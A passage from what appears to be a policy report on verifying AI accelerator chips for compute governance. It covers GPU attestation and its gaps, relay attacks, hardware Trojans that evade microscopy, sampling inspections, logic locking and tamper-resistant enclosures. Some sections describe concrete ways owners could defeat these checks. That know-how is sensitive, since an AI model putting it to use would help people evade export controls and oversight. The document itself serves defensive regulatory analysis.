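NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds its firmware and drivers, then signs and hosts those values. It also runs the revocation service and the remote verification service. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the verification service, that service operates in a protected area of a cloud server and returns a signed result. A regulator using it would leave the checking to NVIDIA and only act on the result, a role that Ruiloba Portilla calls the relying party.

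Verifiers who use another company's service may still depend on NVIDIA. Intel offers a service that can check the CPU and GPU together, but when it does, it verifies only the CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA. Verifiers can also use NVIDIA's software to make the comparison on their own computers, but they would still be relying on NVIDIA's reference values. They could not calculate those values independently, because the firmware's source code is not available for them to compile. A successful check is therefore good evidence that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA released, but not that the firmware enforces the rules.

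The service's operator also chooses what passes. Until December 2024, NVIDIA's service accepted pre-release drivers whose reference files had certificates "on hold", a temporary form of revocation. Since then, it has accepted them only if the client asks it to. NVIDIA wanted customers to be able to test early drivers, but a regulator might not want test software to pass at all, and should set that rule itself.

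A foreign state would have further objections to using NVIDIA's service. According to NVIDIA's privacy notice, the service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, so an American company would learn which chips the state was checking and from where. NVIDIA could also make genuine chips fail the check by revoking their certificates, perhaps under orders from its government. The state could save copies of the reference files and verify reports on its own machines, but it would miss legitimate revocations unless it kept contacting NVIDIA.

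A chip that nobody has tampered with can also fail to match its reference values. On some Hopper GPUs with a faulty memory channel, a diagnostic procedure permanently switches the channel off by burning fuses. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements change. NVIDIA lists five driver versions with which such GPUs may fail attestation, and advises customers to upgrade. The case suggests that the measurements detect some changes to fuses. It also shows that a regulator should investigate a mismatch before punishing anyone, because a repair and an attack can produce the same error.

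### A report that passes

The invented report below combines fields from Caliptra with some from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results that NVIDIA's verification software produces. In this example, version 5 is the first firmware with governance functions, and the regulator's inventory shows chip 0417 in slot 3 of server 12.

| Field | Value in the report | What the verifier looks for |
|---|---|---|
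| Nonce | 8f3a | The number it has just sent to slot 3 |
| Device ID | 0417 | The chip listed for that slot |
| Certificates | Complete chain | Valid signatures back to a trusted key, with none revoked |
| Firmware hash | 7c41 | The reference value for version 5 |
| Firmware version | 5 | A version still on the approved list |
| Minimum version | 5 | At least 5 |
| Rollback-disable fuse | Not set | Not set |
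| Lifecycle state | Production | Production |
| Debug access | Closed | Closed |
| Updates since cold start | None | No unapproved version in the log |

The verifier accepts this report. A Caliptra chip would present some of the fields less conveniently. For example, it reports the rollback-disable fuse only as part of a single hash, which also covers eight other settings, including the vendor's and owner's key hashes. The verifier calculates the hash for the settings it wants and compares it with the chip's. If they differ, it can hash other likely combinations to find which setting is wrong.

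### Reports to reject

If the minimum version is 4 and everything else is the same, a check that looks only at hashes and signatures will pass, but the owner can go back to version 4 as soon as the check is over. The regulator should reject the report unless the chip is still in its testing period after an update.

NVIDIA's list of claims has fields for the driver and VBIOS versions but none for a minimum version. One of the fuse measurements may cover this, but a regulator would have to ask NVIDIA which one. From the published claims alone, the regulator could not tell this chip from one permanently locked to version 5.

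Now suppose the minimum version is 5 but debug access is open. The matching hash then proves little, because someone could have changed the code in memory after start-up. They might also have read the signing key, so the verifier has little reason to trust the other fields either. NVIDIA's claims include the debug state, but it is unclear from the list whether open debug access makes the overall result fail, so a regulator should read the debug field directly.

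A Caliptra chip should not be able to produce this report, because it erases its secrets before it opens debug access. It replaces its device secret with a publicly known debug value, so any identity key it then derives will not match the vendor's certificate. The verifier would reject the chip even if it ignored the debug field, which makes this a better design than relying on the verifier to check that field.

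In the last case, every security field is correct but the device ID is 0962. The verifier sent its nonce to slot 3 of server 12, where the owner has installed a chip without governance firmware. The owner's software passed the nonce to a compliant chip in another server and sent back that chip's report. The nonce can't prevent this relay attack, because the report is fresh and comes from a genuine chip.

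The verifier can detect this attack because the inventory lists chip 0962 in a different slot. Without an inventory, the verifier would have accepted the report, and the owner could have used one compliant chip to produce the reports for a whole room of others. Comparing device IDs across all the reports would reveal that reuse, but it would not catch an owner who had as many compliant chips elsewhere as there were chips in the room.

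A relay is also dangerous if the regulator responds to a passed check by sending the chip something valuable, such as a licence, because a different chip may receive it. The regulator can prevent this by naming the device ID in the licence, as Petrie proposes, or by encrypting what it sends with a key that the checked chip included in its signed report.

Checking a whole rack is harder. In the summary of a June conference talk on attestation for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed relay and substitution attacks among the challenges of binding separate components into one trusted system. The compute and switch chips each have their own reports, and valid reports from all of them do not prove that the chips are in the same rack. NVIDIA's newest attestation claims include an optional list of the connections between a GPU and its switches, which may help a verifier check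 this.

Nertney and Gilson also mention extending attestation to whole fleets and to "out-of-band" checks, which normally means reaching a device through the server's management system rather than its main operating system. Out-of-band checks would suit a regulator better than checks that the customer's own software has to start.

### What a valid report leaves unproved

Even a report that passes every check covers one chip at one moment. Repeated challenges and a good inventory close some of the gaps:

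| Gap | Repeated challenges | Inventory of chips |
|---|---|---|
| A listed chip does not answer | Show how long it has been silent | Identifies the chip |
| A chip is not on any list | No help | Helps only if based on independent counts |
| The owner changes firmware between reports | Help if the deadline is short | No help |
| An attacker takes over approved firmware while it runs | Little help | No help |
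| Someone has altered the hardware | No help | Helps inspectors choose samples |
| The chip is doing forbidden work | No help | No help |

If 10,000 chips are on the list and 9,940 respond, the regulator knows which 60 are missing, but not whether they are broken, switched off or in another country. It could allow a few days for repairs and then ask to see any chip that has not responded by then. Finding unlisted chips still requires factory counts and sales records that the owner does not control.

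A regulator could also keep the public key of every chip in its inventory, so it would not have to rely on the vendor's certificates after registration. OpenTitan allows a similar arrangement, in which the chip signs its own certificate and the verifier looks it up in a registry. Whoever maintains the registry can revoke a single chip without affecting the rest, but has to make sure that each entry came from a real chip.

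Repeated challenges work best against an owner who switches between firmware versions. Suppose a chip still accepts version 4, and its owner runs that version 10% of the time. The regulator challenges the chip once a day at a random moment. The probability of catching version 4 at least once in 30 days is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

This assumes the chip has to answer before the owner could restart it with version 5. If a restart takes five minutes and the deadline is an hour, the owner can restart the chip after every challenge and never be caught. A short deadline will produce more false alarms from network faults, so the regulator should send another challenge before treating a missed answer as a violation. If an owner misses answers much more often than others do, that is a reason to inspect.

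An attack on running firmware is much harder to detect. If an attacker exploits a bug in version 5 after start-up, the firmware still has its approved key and can sign a correct answer to every challenge. A cold restart would remove malicious code held only in memory, but the attacker could use the same bug again, so the vendor has to fix the bug and the regulator has to withdraw its approval of the old version.

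Gu and colleagues found signs that an H100's host retains some influence after a successful attestation. They scanned the GPU's 16-megabyte control-register space from the host. With confidential computing switched on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values, and no public documentation explains what each register does. They also found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents of certain commands between the driver and the GPU but not the queue information around them, so a hostile host might be able to repeat, reorder or leave out commands. The team did not demonstrate a way to bypass governance firmware, and it reported its findings to NVIDIA. Still, a regulator would want to know what an owner can do through the registers and command queues, because using them would not change the attestation.

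Altered hardware can also leave a report unchanged, because the measurements cover code and settings, not the circuits that run them. A chip with a malicious circuit can load approved firmware and report its hash correctly. An attacker who physically extracts the device secret can sign reports without the chip. If an owner moves chip 0417 to a secret site and leaves a device in slot 3 that forwards the chip's messages, every field in the report will be correct. Only an inspection or a location check based on response times might reveal the move.

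Finally, the GPU's report does not show what the GPU is being used for. A GPU can run the same firmware whether it is training a weather model or a model that designs weapons. If the regulator also has the CPU's attestation, it can learn which software started in the virtual machine, provided the owner has disclosed that software in advance. But a general training program may read its data and instructions after it starts, so its hash would be the same for both models. The regulator would need separate evidence about the data, or access to the finished model.

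## Inspecting hardware for changes that attestation misses

Attestation does not measure a chip's circuits. If someone at the foundry alters a chip so that the firmware's halt command never reaches the arithmetic units, the chip still signs a valid report because its firmware is unchanged. It also keeps computing after its licence runs out.

Attestation can also miss changes to the board, because the GPU measures only itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that network controllers can read an accelerator's memory directly. A controller with malicious firmware could copy a developer's model while the GPU beside it passed attestation.

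### Changes to the die, the package and the board

| Place | Who could change it | What the attacker needs | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Foundry staff, or anyone who can alter the layout file before the foundry makes masks | Access to the file and a detailed understanding of the design | Every die printed from those masks |
| Package | The packaging company, or a workshop with similar equipment | Precision machinery, spare dies or memory, and some chips to ruin | One chip or one production run |
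| Board | The server builder, a reseller, a courier or the owner | A replacement part and a soldering station, or only a screwdriver for a plug-in module | One board at a time |

Altering the die need not be expensive. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who swaps a few standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that make up a design. One foundry employee with access to the layout file could do this, as could an outsider who intercepted the file on its way to the foundry. The foundry would then unknowingly make the altered chips using its normal process. A vendor can make this harder by signing the file and logging every change to it.

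The attacker's main difficulty is altering only some of the chips. A change in the masks appears in every chip made with them, including those that go to laboratories and to the attacker's own side. To alter only some wafers, the foundry would need a second version of at least some masks, which probably costs millions of dollars for a leading-edge process. An attacker who wants to compromise only a few hundred chips would probably do better to tamper with their packages or boards.

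For the same reason, Petrie and Aarne see an advantage in putting governance hardware on the accelerator's main die. A factory can leave a separate component off some boards, but it can't leave out part of a die without new masks.

### Checks when a server arrives

Board changes cost the least to make and to find. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes how to find them. The method relies on a signed manufacturing record, often called a platform certificate, which the manufacturer stores in each machine. The record lists the machine's parts and is tied to the machine's identity, so nobody can move it to another machine unnoticed. The buyer checks the signature, uses software to list the parts present, and compares the two lists. The buyer can repeat the check while the machine is in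 use.

Boyens and colleagues built a working prototype with laptops, ordinary servers and hard drives from companies including Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Seagate. They list no AI accelerators, but the method would suit an accelerator tray. Suppose the record for a tray lists four GPUs and a network controller with serial number 5510, and the software finds the right GPUs but a controller numbered 7824. A technician may have replaced a faulty part, in which case whoever did the repair should have signed an updated record. If there is no signed update, the regulator should have the tray opened.

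A malicious part could report the serial number of the part it replaced. For a GPU, the verifier can avoid this problem by asking for an attestation, which requires the device secret, but many smaller components have no such secret. An added component that never responds to the software won't appear on the list. The server builder may also write the record itself, in which case its signature shows only what the builder claims to have installed. A vendor could at least compare the GPUs in these records with those it shipped to the builder.

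Some of these gaps need physical inspection. An inspector can compare both sides of the board with photographs of a board that the vendor's engineers have checked, looking for extra parts, missing parts and signs of resoldering. X-rays can show joints and components hidden under a chip or inside the board. The X-ray equipment used in electronics factories cannot resolve transistors, so it doesn't help detect a changed die. But both methods leave the board usable, and an inspector can use them on hundreds of boards.

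### Other controllers and their firmware

The inspector should also read every firmware store on the board by connecting a reader directly to each memory chip, because a controller running malicious firmware could respond to a software request with a clean copy. The inspector then compares the hash of each store with the vendor's reference value. Some stores also contain logs or settings that differ between machines, so the vendor has to specify which parts should match. If the memory is inside a larger chip and has no external connections, the verifier has to rely on a signed measurement from that chip.

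A server has many of these programs. The BMC, the small controller for remote management, has its own. On servers that follow a standard called DC-SCM, it sits on a plug-in module that operators can replace without changing the motherboard, according to Petrie and Aarne. This makes both repairs and attacks easier. If each tray in a Vera Rubin rack has one management controller, the rack has 27 of them. The network controllers also contain programmable processors, and NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU for jobs such as security and chip management.

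A compromised BMC can't make a GPU with secure boot run unsigned firmware, but if it supplies the firmware at start-up, as Caliptra allows, it may be able to choose which signed version the GPU runs. A regulator should therefore ask the vendor to list every programmable component, along with who signs its firmware and how an outsider can read that firmware.

### Comparing a die with its design

Checking a chip's circuits usually means destroying the chip. The best public test of this kind of inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which used four real chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. A red team edited each chip's design file to create ten differences from the silicon, and a blue team had to find them. For someone comparing the chip with the file, this is equivalent to manufacturing an altered chip.

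In each chip, four of the differences were extra logic cells in places where the design had only filler (cells with no function that occupy spare space). In the other six, one logic cell had taken the place of another. The blue team worked as follows:

1. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip until the cells were visible.
2. They photographed the area in small tiles with a scanning electron microscope and joined the tiles into one image.
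3. They aligned the image with the design file, so that software could cut out each cell and label it with its supposed type.
4. In filler cells, the software looked for vias, tiny metal contacts that show up as bright dots. Filler should have none.
5. It compared every other cell with a reference image of the same type and flagged those that looked different.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
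|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, and all three misses were swapped cells at 28 nanometres. They also had 517 false alarms, many caused by dust or debris, which is few enough to check by hand. Each chip needed two to five hours of computing in addition to the microscope time. They do not report what the inspection cost in money.

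These chips were tiny. The 28-nanometre one had an area of 0.962 square millimetres, so the microscope needed about 37 hours per square millimetre. An AI accelerator die can be around 800 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would take

800 × 37.4 ≈ 29,900 hours ≈ 3.4 years

to photograph it, and smaller features would probably need finer and slower images. Several microscopes could share the work, but few regulators would do this often.

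Imaging only the root of trust is much more practical. The whole Caliptra block is roughly similar in logic gate count to the 28-nanometre chip in the study, so a laboratory might photograph it in days. The laboratory would also have to trace the wires from the block to the circuits it controls, because an attacker could leave the root of trust unchanged and cut its halt signal elsewhere on the die.

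All of this requires the design file, which vendors guard closely. The comparison also can't detect a malicious circuit that the vendor included in the file, because the silicon will match the design. A regulator that distrusts the vendor therefore needs experts to review the design as well.

### Cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues thought that better microscopes and software might catch what they had missed. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to find out whether the images or the cells themselves had caused the misses. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples to cancel out noise and produce a clean map of its vias. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, scoring each pair from 0 (no vias in common) to 1 (identical).

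The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for 28 nanometres, so the smaller cells are more alike regardless of image quality. Five pairs at 28 nanometres had identical via patterns, as did one pair each at 90 and 40. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0. Swapping one for the other could invert a signal without changing any wiring.

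Their software found all 24 of the swapped cells in the original test, including the three that the blue team had missed. It also raised more than 5,000 false alarms at 65 nanometres, where it mistook bright specks for vias. But the red team had chosen its cells at random, and an attacker who knew about the identical pairs would use those. To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues designed, but did not manufacture, versions of a small open-source processor in which a handful of such swaps disabled the protection of privileged memory.

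A simple test would expose that change, because any program that tried to read protected memory would succeed. A stealthier Trojan would stay dormant until it received a rare trigger, which ordinary tests are unlikely to produce, but it would need many more altered cells, making it easier to find under a microscope. Functional tests and microscopy therefore complement each other. For governance firmware, the functional tests should include attempts to break the rules, such as running a chip past the end of its licence and loading unsigned code.

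The vendor can also remove the identical pairs from its design. At 28 nanometres, this meant setting the design software to avoid nine types of cell, which made the chip only 0.013% larger and 0.047% slower. An attacker could still insert the forbidden cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the design. The precaution affects size and speed so little that a regulator could reasonably require it for any chip that carries governance firmware.

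Inspection wouldn't catch every hidden change. A foundry can alter the silicon's chemical treatment, which affects how a transistor behaves without changing its shape. Some electron-microscope methods can reveal this, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive and difficult to use across a whole die.

### The processes used for AI chips

Nobody appears to have published a similar test on the 5- and 3-nanometre processes that TSMC uses for current accelerators. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to tell apart as they shrink, but they have data from only one 28-nanometre library, so this is still a guess, though a reasonable one. A vendor could test the prediction without a microscope by running their comparison on the foundry's cell drawings.

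X-rays can already show finer details. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes imaging a commercial 7-nanometre chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to study individual transistors. The X-rays came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. The researchers had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide, so this too destroyed the chip. Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, which could in theory fall to one.

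Even at one hour per sample, examining a whole die of 800 square millimetres would take one instrument more than 4,500 years. Each sample covers a circle 5 micrometres across, or about 20 square micrometres, so the die would need 40 million samples. A laboratory could use the method to examine a few cells that looked suspicious under an electron microscope.

The same institute has a related technique that doesn't require cutting out a sample, and has used it to image a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. If the technique becomes faster and sharper, inspectors might one day image a chip and then use the same chip, but *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) quotes an assessment that such research is still at an early stage.

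### How many chips to inspect

An inspector who has to destroy chips can check only a sample. If a fraction p of a large batch is bad, the probability that n random samples are all good is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one bad chip, this has to be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The last column uses the batch of 42,000 chips from the earlier example.

| Share of bad chips | Samples needed | Bad chips in a batch of 42,000 |
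|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4,200 |
| 1% | 299 | 420 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 42 |

The number of samples needed is roughly 3 ÷ p, so finding a problem one-tenth as common takes ten times as many. Sampling enough chips to find a problem that affects 0.1% of them would use up 7% of the batch. Most regulators would also have little reason to aim for this, because 0.1% of the batch is 42 chips, too few to fill one 72-chip rack.

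Microscope time is a tighter limit. At 40 hours per chip for the root of trust alone, inspecting 299 chips would take about 16 months of continuous use on one microscope. But a change in the masks affects whole wafers, and factories usually process wafers in lots of 25. If 1,000 wafers were processed in 40 lots, an inspector could examine one chip from each lot in about 67 days. The sample would include a bad chip from any lot that the foundry had altered throughout, provided the lot records are accurate.

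Boards need larger samples than dies because someone can tamper with just one board. Larger samples are practical because photographs, X-rays and firmware readings are fast and don't destroy the board. A sensible programme might image 40 dies and check 3,000 boards.

### When sampling fails

The formula assumes every chip is equally likely to be picked. If the vendor chooses which chips to send to the laboratory, or the inspector always visits the same production line, the factory can make sure those chips are clean, and the inspector could destroy 2,995 of them without learning anything about the rest.

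To prevent this, the factory has to finish the chips before anyone knows which ones the inspector will take. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* recommends a method called cut-and-choose, in which the verifier picks part of a batch at random for destruction and uses the remainder. For AI chips it could go like this:

1. The vendor registers the device ID of every chip in a finished batch.
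2. The verifier draws IDs at random from that list.
3. Each chosen chip signs a nonce to show that it is the one on the list.
4. The inspector takes it away immediately, and nobody from the factory handles it again.

Step 3 fails if the factory kept copies of the device secrets, because it could then load a bad chip's identity into a clean one. Taking some samples from customers' data centres would make this substitution harder, since the factory would have to reach chips it no longer had. The method also can't sample chips that the vendor never registered.

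Taking more samples can make up for a test that misses bad chips at random. Suppose the test detects only half of the bad chips it examines, as the blue team did with swapped cells at 28 nanometres. Each sample from a batch with 1% bad chips then has a 0.5% chance of revealing one, and the inspector needs 598 samples instead of 299. But if the foundry has made the same invisible swap in every bad chip, the test will miss it every time, so more samples won't help and the verifier needs a different test.

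Inspectors could measure each chip's power use or timing and look for chips that differ from known good ones. This does no damage, so it can cover the whole batch. *Design for Assurance* (2023) notes that taking a few chips apart can support such measurements by showing exactly how the chip is built. It also warns that normal variation between chips makes the results less precise. A Trojan of two or three cells would probably be too small to distinguish from that variation.

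### Hiding the design from the factory

Other defences try to keep the foundry from understanding the circuit well enough to alter it. In logic locking, the designer adds gates that work correctly only when the chip holds a secret key. In a simple version, an extra gate combines a signal with one bit of the key:

output = signal XOR key bit

If the correct key bit is 0, the gate passes the signal unchanged, while a 1 would invert it. With 128 such gates, a foundry that doesn't know the key faces 2^128 possible circuits. *TroLLoc* (2024) proposes combining logic locking with a hardened layout to defend against hardware Trojans.

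Locking could also help with surplus production. The 840 chips from the 20 secret wafers in the earlier example would not work until someone loaded the key. But chips from the same masks normally need the same key, so one leaked key would unlock them all. The vendor would also have to load the key without revealing it to the test house.

Researchers have shown repeatedly that an attacker who has a logic-locked design and one working chip can feed both the same inputs and eliminate the keys that give wrong answers. Attacks of this kind broke many locking schemes, and other attacks have since broken some of the replacements. A foundry has the layout and could buy a working chip from a distributor. It could also change the masks to bypass the gates that locking adds. Logic locking may still deter a thief with limited skill, but a regulator should not count on it against a foundry acting for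 a government.

In split fabrication, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and another adds the upper layers, so the first never sees the complete circuit. But design software tends to place connected cells close together, and researchers have used this to guess many of the missing connections. Designers can make this guessing harder by placing cells misleadingly or moving more wires to the upper layers, but this makes the chip slower or larger. It would probably also be hard to find a second company able to finish TSMC's wafers for a leading-edge accelerator.

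Both methods also conflict with outside review, because once the vendor publishes a design for foreign experts to study, little of it stays hidden from the foundry.

Petrie and Aarne suggest dividing production so that the design can be public. The accelerator could contain three small governance processors from different manufacturers, all running the same instructions. If one processor's output differs, the accelerator follows the other two, so an attacker would have to make compatible changes at two manufacturers. They also suggest running the governance logic on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit its user configures after manufacture. The foundry would not know which part of the FPGA would do what, and the chip's regular structure might make changes easier to spot under a microscope. The configuration would need the same protection as firmware, because anyone who could replace it could remove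 the governance logic without changing the silicon.

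## Resisting tampering after delivery

After delivery, the most likely attacker is the chip's owner, who can ruin a few chips while learning to break the rest. According to the announcement of a talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, an attacker with enough time can modify a chip or read its secrets, even while it is running.

Vendors did not design today's accelerators to withstand physical tampering. Ansari quotes RAND's conclusion that the security features of the H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which showed that someone with physical access to a server could steal attestation keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD processors and use them to defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker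 News (2025). Intel and AMD published advisories but do not intend to issue mitigations, SC Media reports.

Vendors generally don't claim that confidential computing stops sophisticated physical attacks, so their response is consistent with what they sell. But a regulator can't treat attestation from such a server as proof if the owner may be hostile.

### How the cost of an attack grows

No chip is likely to be unbreakable, so the practical question is how much it costs to break thousands of them. Rohlf (2024) argues that the cost of defeating an on-chip mechanism should grow at least in line with the number of chips. An attacker's bill has two parts:

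total cost = cost of developing the attack + number of chips × cost per chip

An attack on a firmware bug shared by every chip may be expensive to develop, but it costs almost nothing to repeat. If the attacker instead has to extract a different secret from each chip, most of the total cost comes from repeating the attack. The costs below are invented.

| | Bug shared by all chips | Secret extracted from each chip |
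|---|---|---|
| Developing the attack | $5 million | $2 million |
| Repeating it on one chip | $10 | $20,000 |
| Total for 100 chips | $5 million | $4 million |
| Total for 10,000 chips | $5.1 million | $202 million |
| Average per chip for 10,000 | $510 | $20,200 |

For 100 chips the two attacks cost about the same. For 10,000, the shared bug is roughly 40 times cheaper to exploit.

Passing Rohlf's test is not enough if attacking each chip costs too little. The main attacker in Petrie's 2025 paper is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $100,000 on each chip, so it could afford even the expensive attack in the table. If it had to unlock a million chips, it would have only $1,000 for each.

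The cost of tampering also depends on whether the verifier keeps an inventory of device IDs. Without one, an attacker could use a single extracted attestation key to sign reports for a whole data centre, and giving each device its own secret would provide no more protection than a shared one.

Rohlf assumes that adversaries will find any exploitable bug, because evading export controls is worth far more to them than breaking into an iPhone. He notes that the protected areas of processors often have memory errors, usually because programmers wrote the code in C. Dalrymple (2025), in the talk *flexHEG*, is more optimistic. He says that HACMS, a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, showed that software can be free of exploitable bugs if its developers prove mathematically that it behaves as specified.

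Such proofs would be valuable for governance firmware, which can be small. But they depend on a correct specification and on hardware that behaves as the proof assumes. An owner who tampers with the circuits can make the hardware behave differently, and Dalrymple himself considers it less clear that anyone can secure hardware against physical attack.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

In firmware licensing, an attacker may need to defeat only one check. Petrie's proposed embedded off-switch repeats the check in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. To get fresh authorisation, each block sends its own nonce to the regulator through the owner, then adds the allowance in the signed reply to its own counter. The block also performs a small task that the chip needs, and subtracts one from the counter each time. When the counter reaches zero, the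 block stops performing the task.

Designers can make the security circuit perform a task the chip needs, which could be as simple as sending data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. An attacker who removes the circuit also removes this function, so the chip no longer computes correctly. Designers can also put the security circuit right beside the circuit it controls, which makes it hard to alter one without damaging the other.

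Each block needs a signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10^8 transistors

4 × 10^8 ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 0.5%

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add protection against induced errors and leaked signals. If each block needed four times as many, the total would be 2%, which is still modest for a chip whose owners have a strong reason to cheat.

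Suppose an attacker can disable any one block without damage 99.9% of the time. The probability of disabling all 10,000 without a single mistake is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%

or about one chip in 22,000. This overstates the protection somewhat, because an accelerator can work with some of its cores switched off, and an attacker could give up the damaged areas. Even so, the attacker would have to make thousands of precise changes to each chip, so the cost would grow with the number of chips as Rohlf recommends.

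Because the main design stores no secrets, there are none for the owner to extract or the test house to copy. This removes much of the difficulty of provisioning chips in an untrusted factory.

Repeating the blocks doesn't protect against a mistake they all share. If the signature circuit has a logical flaw, one attack may unlock every block on every chip, and no update can repair a circuit. Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can also license any chip that accepts it. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches and mixing several types of block on each chip.

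Some of those types rely on secrets again. In one, each block shares its own 256-bit key with the regulator, so a chip with 10,000 such blocks would need 10,000 keys, and the factory might see them. Another uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and the regulator must supply 50 of them, selected by the block, at every renewal. About 100 renewals over five years would reveal up to half the bits, so these blocks would need monthly licences instead of daily ones.

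The blocks would also add to the regulator's work after a power cut. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with 10,000 blocks each, the regulator would have to answer a billion nonces. At 100,000 signatures a second, that would take nearly three hours, unless the designer finds a way for one signature to cover many blocks. If someone destroyed every copy of the regulator's key, no chip could ever get another licence, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

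### flexHEG's second processor

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts an AI accelerator and a small guarantee processor inside one secure enclosure, which protects both from the owner. Dalrymple developed the original concept, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out a broader version. The guarantee processor checks what the accelerator does. It can either just sign reports or also block work that breaks a rule. Its firmware can be updated, which raises the question of who may change the rules.

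A separate processor is easier to trust than the accelerator because it can be small and its design can be public. To check the accelerator's work, it could read the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic and power use. It could also repeat some of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be about as fast as one of the 192 main processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. If it rechecks one result in 192, chosen at random, an owner who falsifies 1,000 results has a chance of only

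(191 ÷ 192)^1,000 ≈ 0.5%

of escaping notice. This works only if the owner can't predict which results the processor will check and the processor can trust the data it reads.

Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock to make the data harder to fake. It puts the guarantee processor on the only path for data and instructions into and out of the accelerator. The processor can monitor all traffic and stop it if necessary, without relying on the accelerator to report its own activity. The interlock encrypts data before it leaves the enclosure, and only accelerators with the right key can decrypt it. The guarantee processors control those keys, so they can limit which accelerators work together.

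Encryption takes computing power. At roughly 75 operations per byte, encrypting all 900 gigabytes a second that an H100 can exchange over NVLink, its fast connection to neighbouring GPUs, would need

900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%

of the chip's capacity, if the chip did the work itself. The slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%, while encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory would take 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits could do this work instead, and network cards already contain them.

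An interlock could also show how much computation went into one model, which a meter on a single chip cannot. Each accelerator would keep a log with separate operation counts for itself and every accelerator whose data it has used, and send that log with its results. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would count its own work twice. Separate counts avoid this by listing 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million accelerators would take up only about 30 megabytes.

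An owner could still stop a training run and later load the half-trained model as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that large inputs should either have an auditor's approval or wait several months. The delay would heavily burden honest developers with new data, so auditors would probably have to approve most of that data.

### The enclosure

A secure enclosure usually has a mesh of fine conductors in its walls and a circuit that constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if the mesh is broken. Other sensors detect sudden changes in temperature, voltage, light or radiation, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off.

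If the sensors detect an intrusion, the system can erase its keys so that nobody can use them to read its data or sign reports. It can also destroy the accelerator. A bank of capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip, or the chip could set thousands of antifuses that stop it from working. Capacitors would suit existing accelerators, but antifuses have to be designed into new ones.

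The enclosure could instead work as a PUF, where the system derives a key from the electrical properties of the enclosure's walls. Damaging a wall would destroy the key, even without a battery. But reading the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Losing the key disables the accelerator only if the accelerator needs it, for example to decrypt its firmware. In that case, a single leaked copy of the decrypted firmware could revive every chip, which would fail Rohlf's test.

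Accelerators are harder to enclose than the small security modules that already have such protection. A Blackwell B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. Accelerators also break down often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems.

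A larger enclosure is easier to fit around standard equipment but harder to keep closed. If 5% of accelerators need repair each year, the chance that a sealed rack of 72 will have at least one failure is

1 − 0.95^72 ≈ 98%

compared with 5% for an enclosure around a single accelerator. The operator could include spare accelerators and leave the broken ones inside. Otherwise inspectors would have to watch routine repairs, since an owner could use a repair to disguise tampering.

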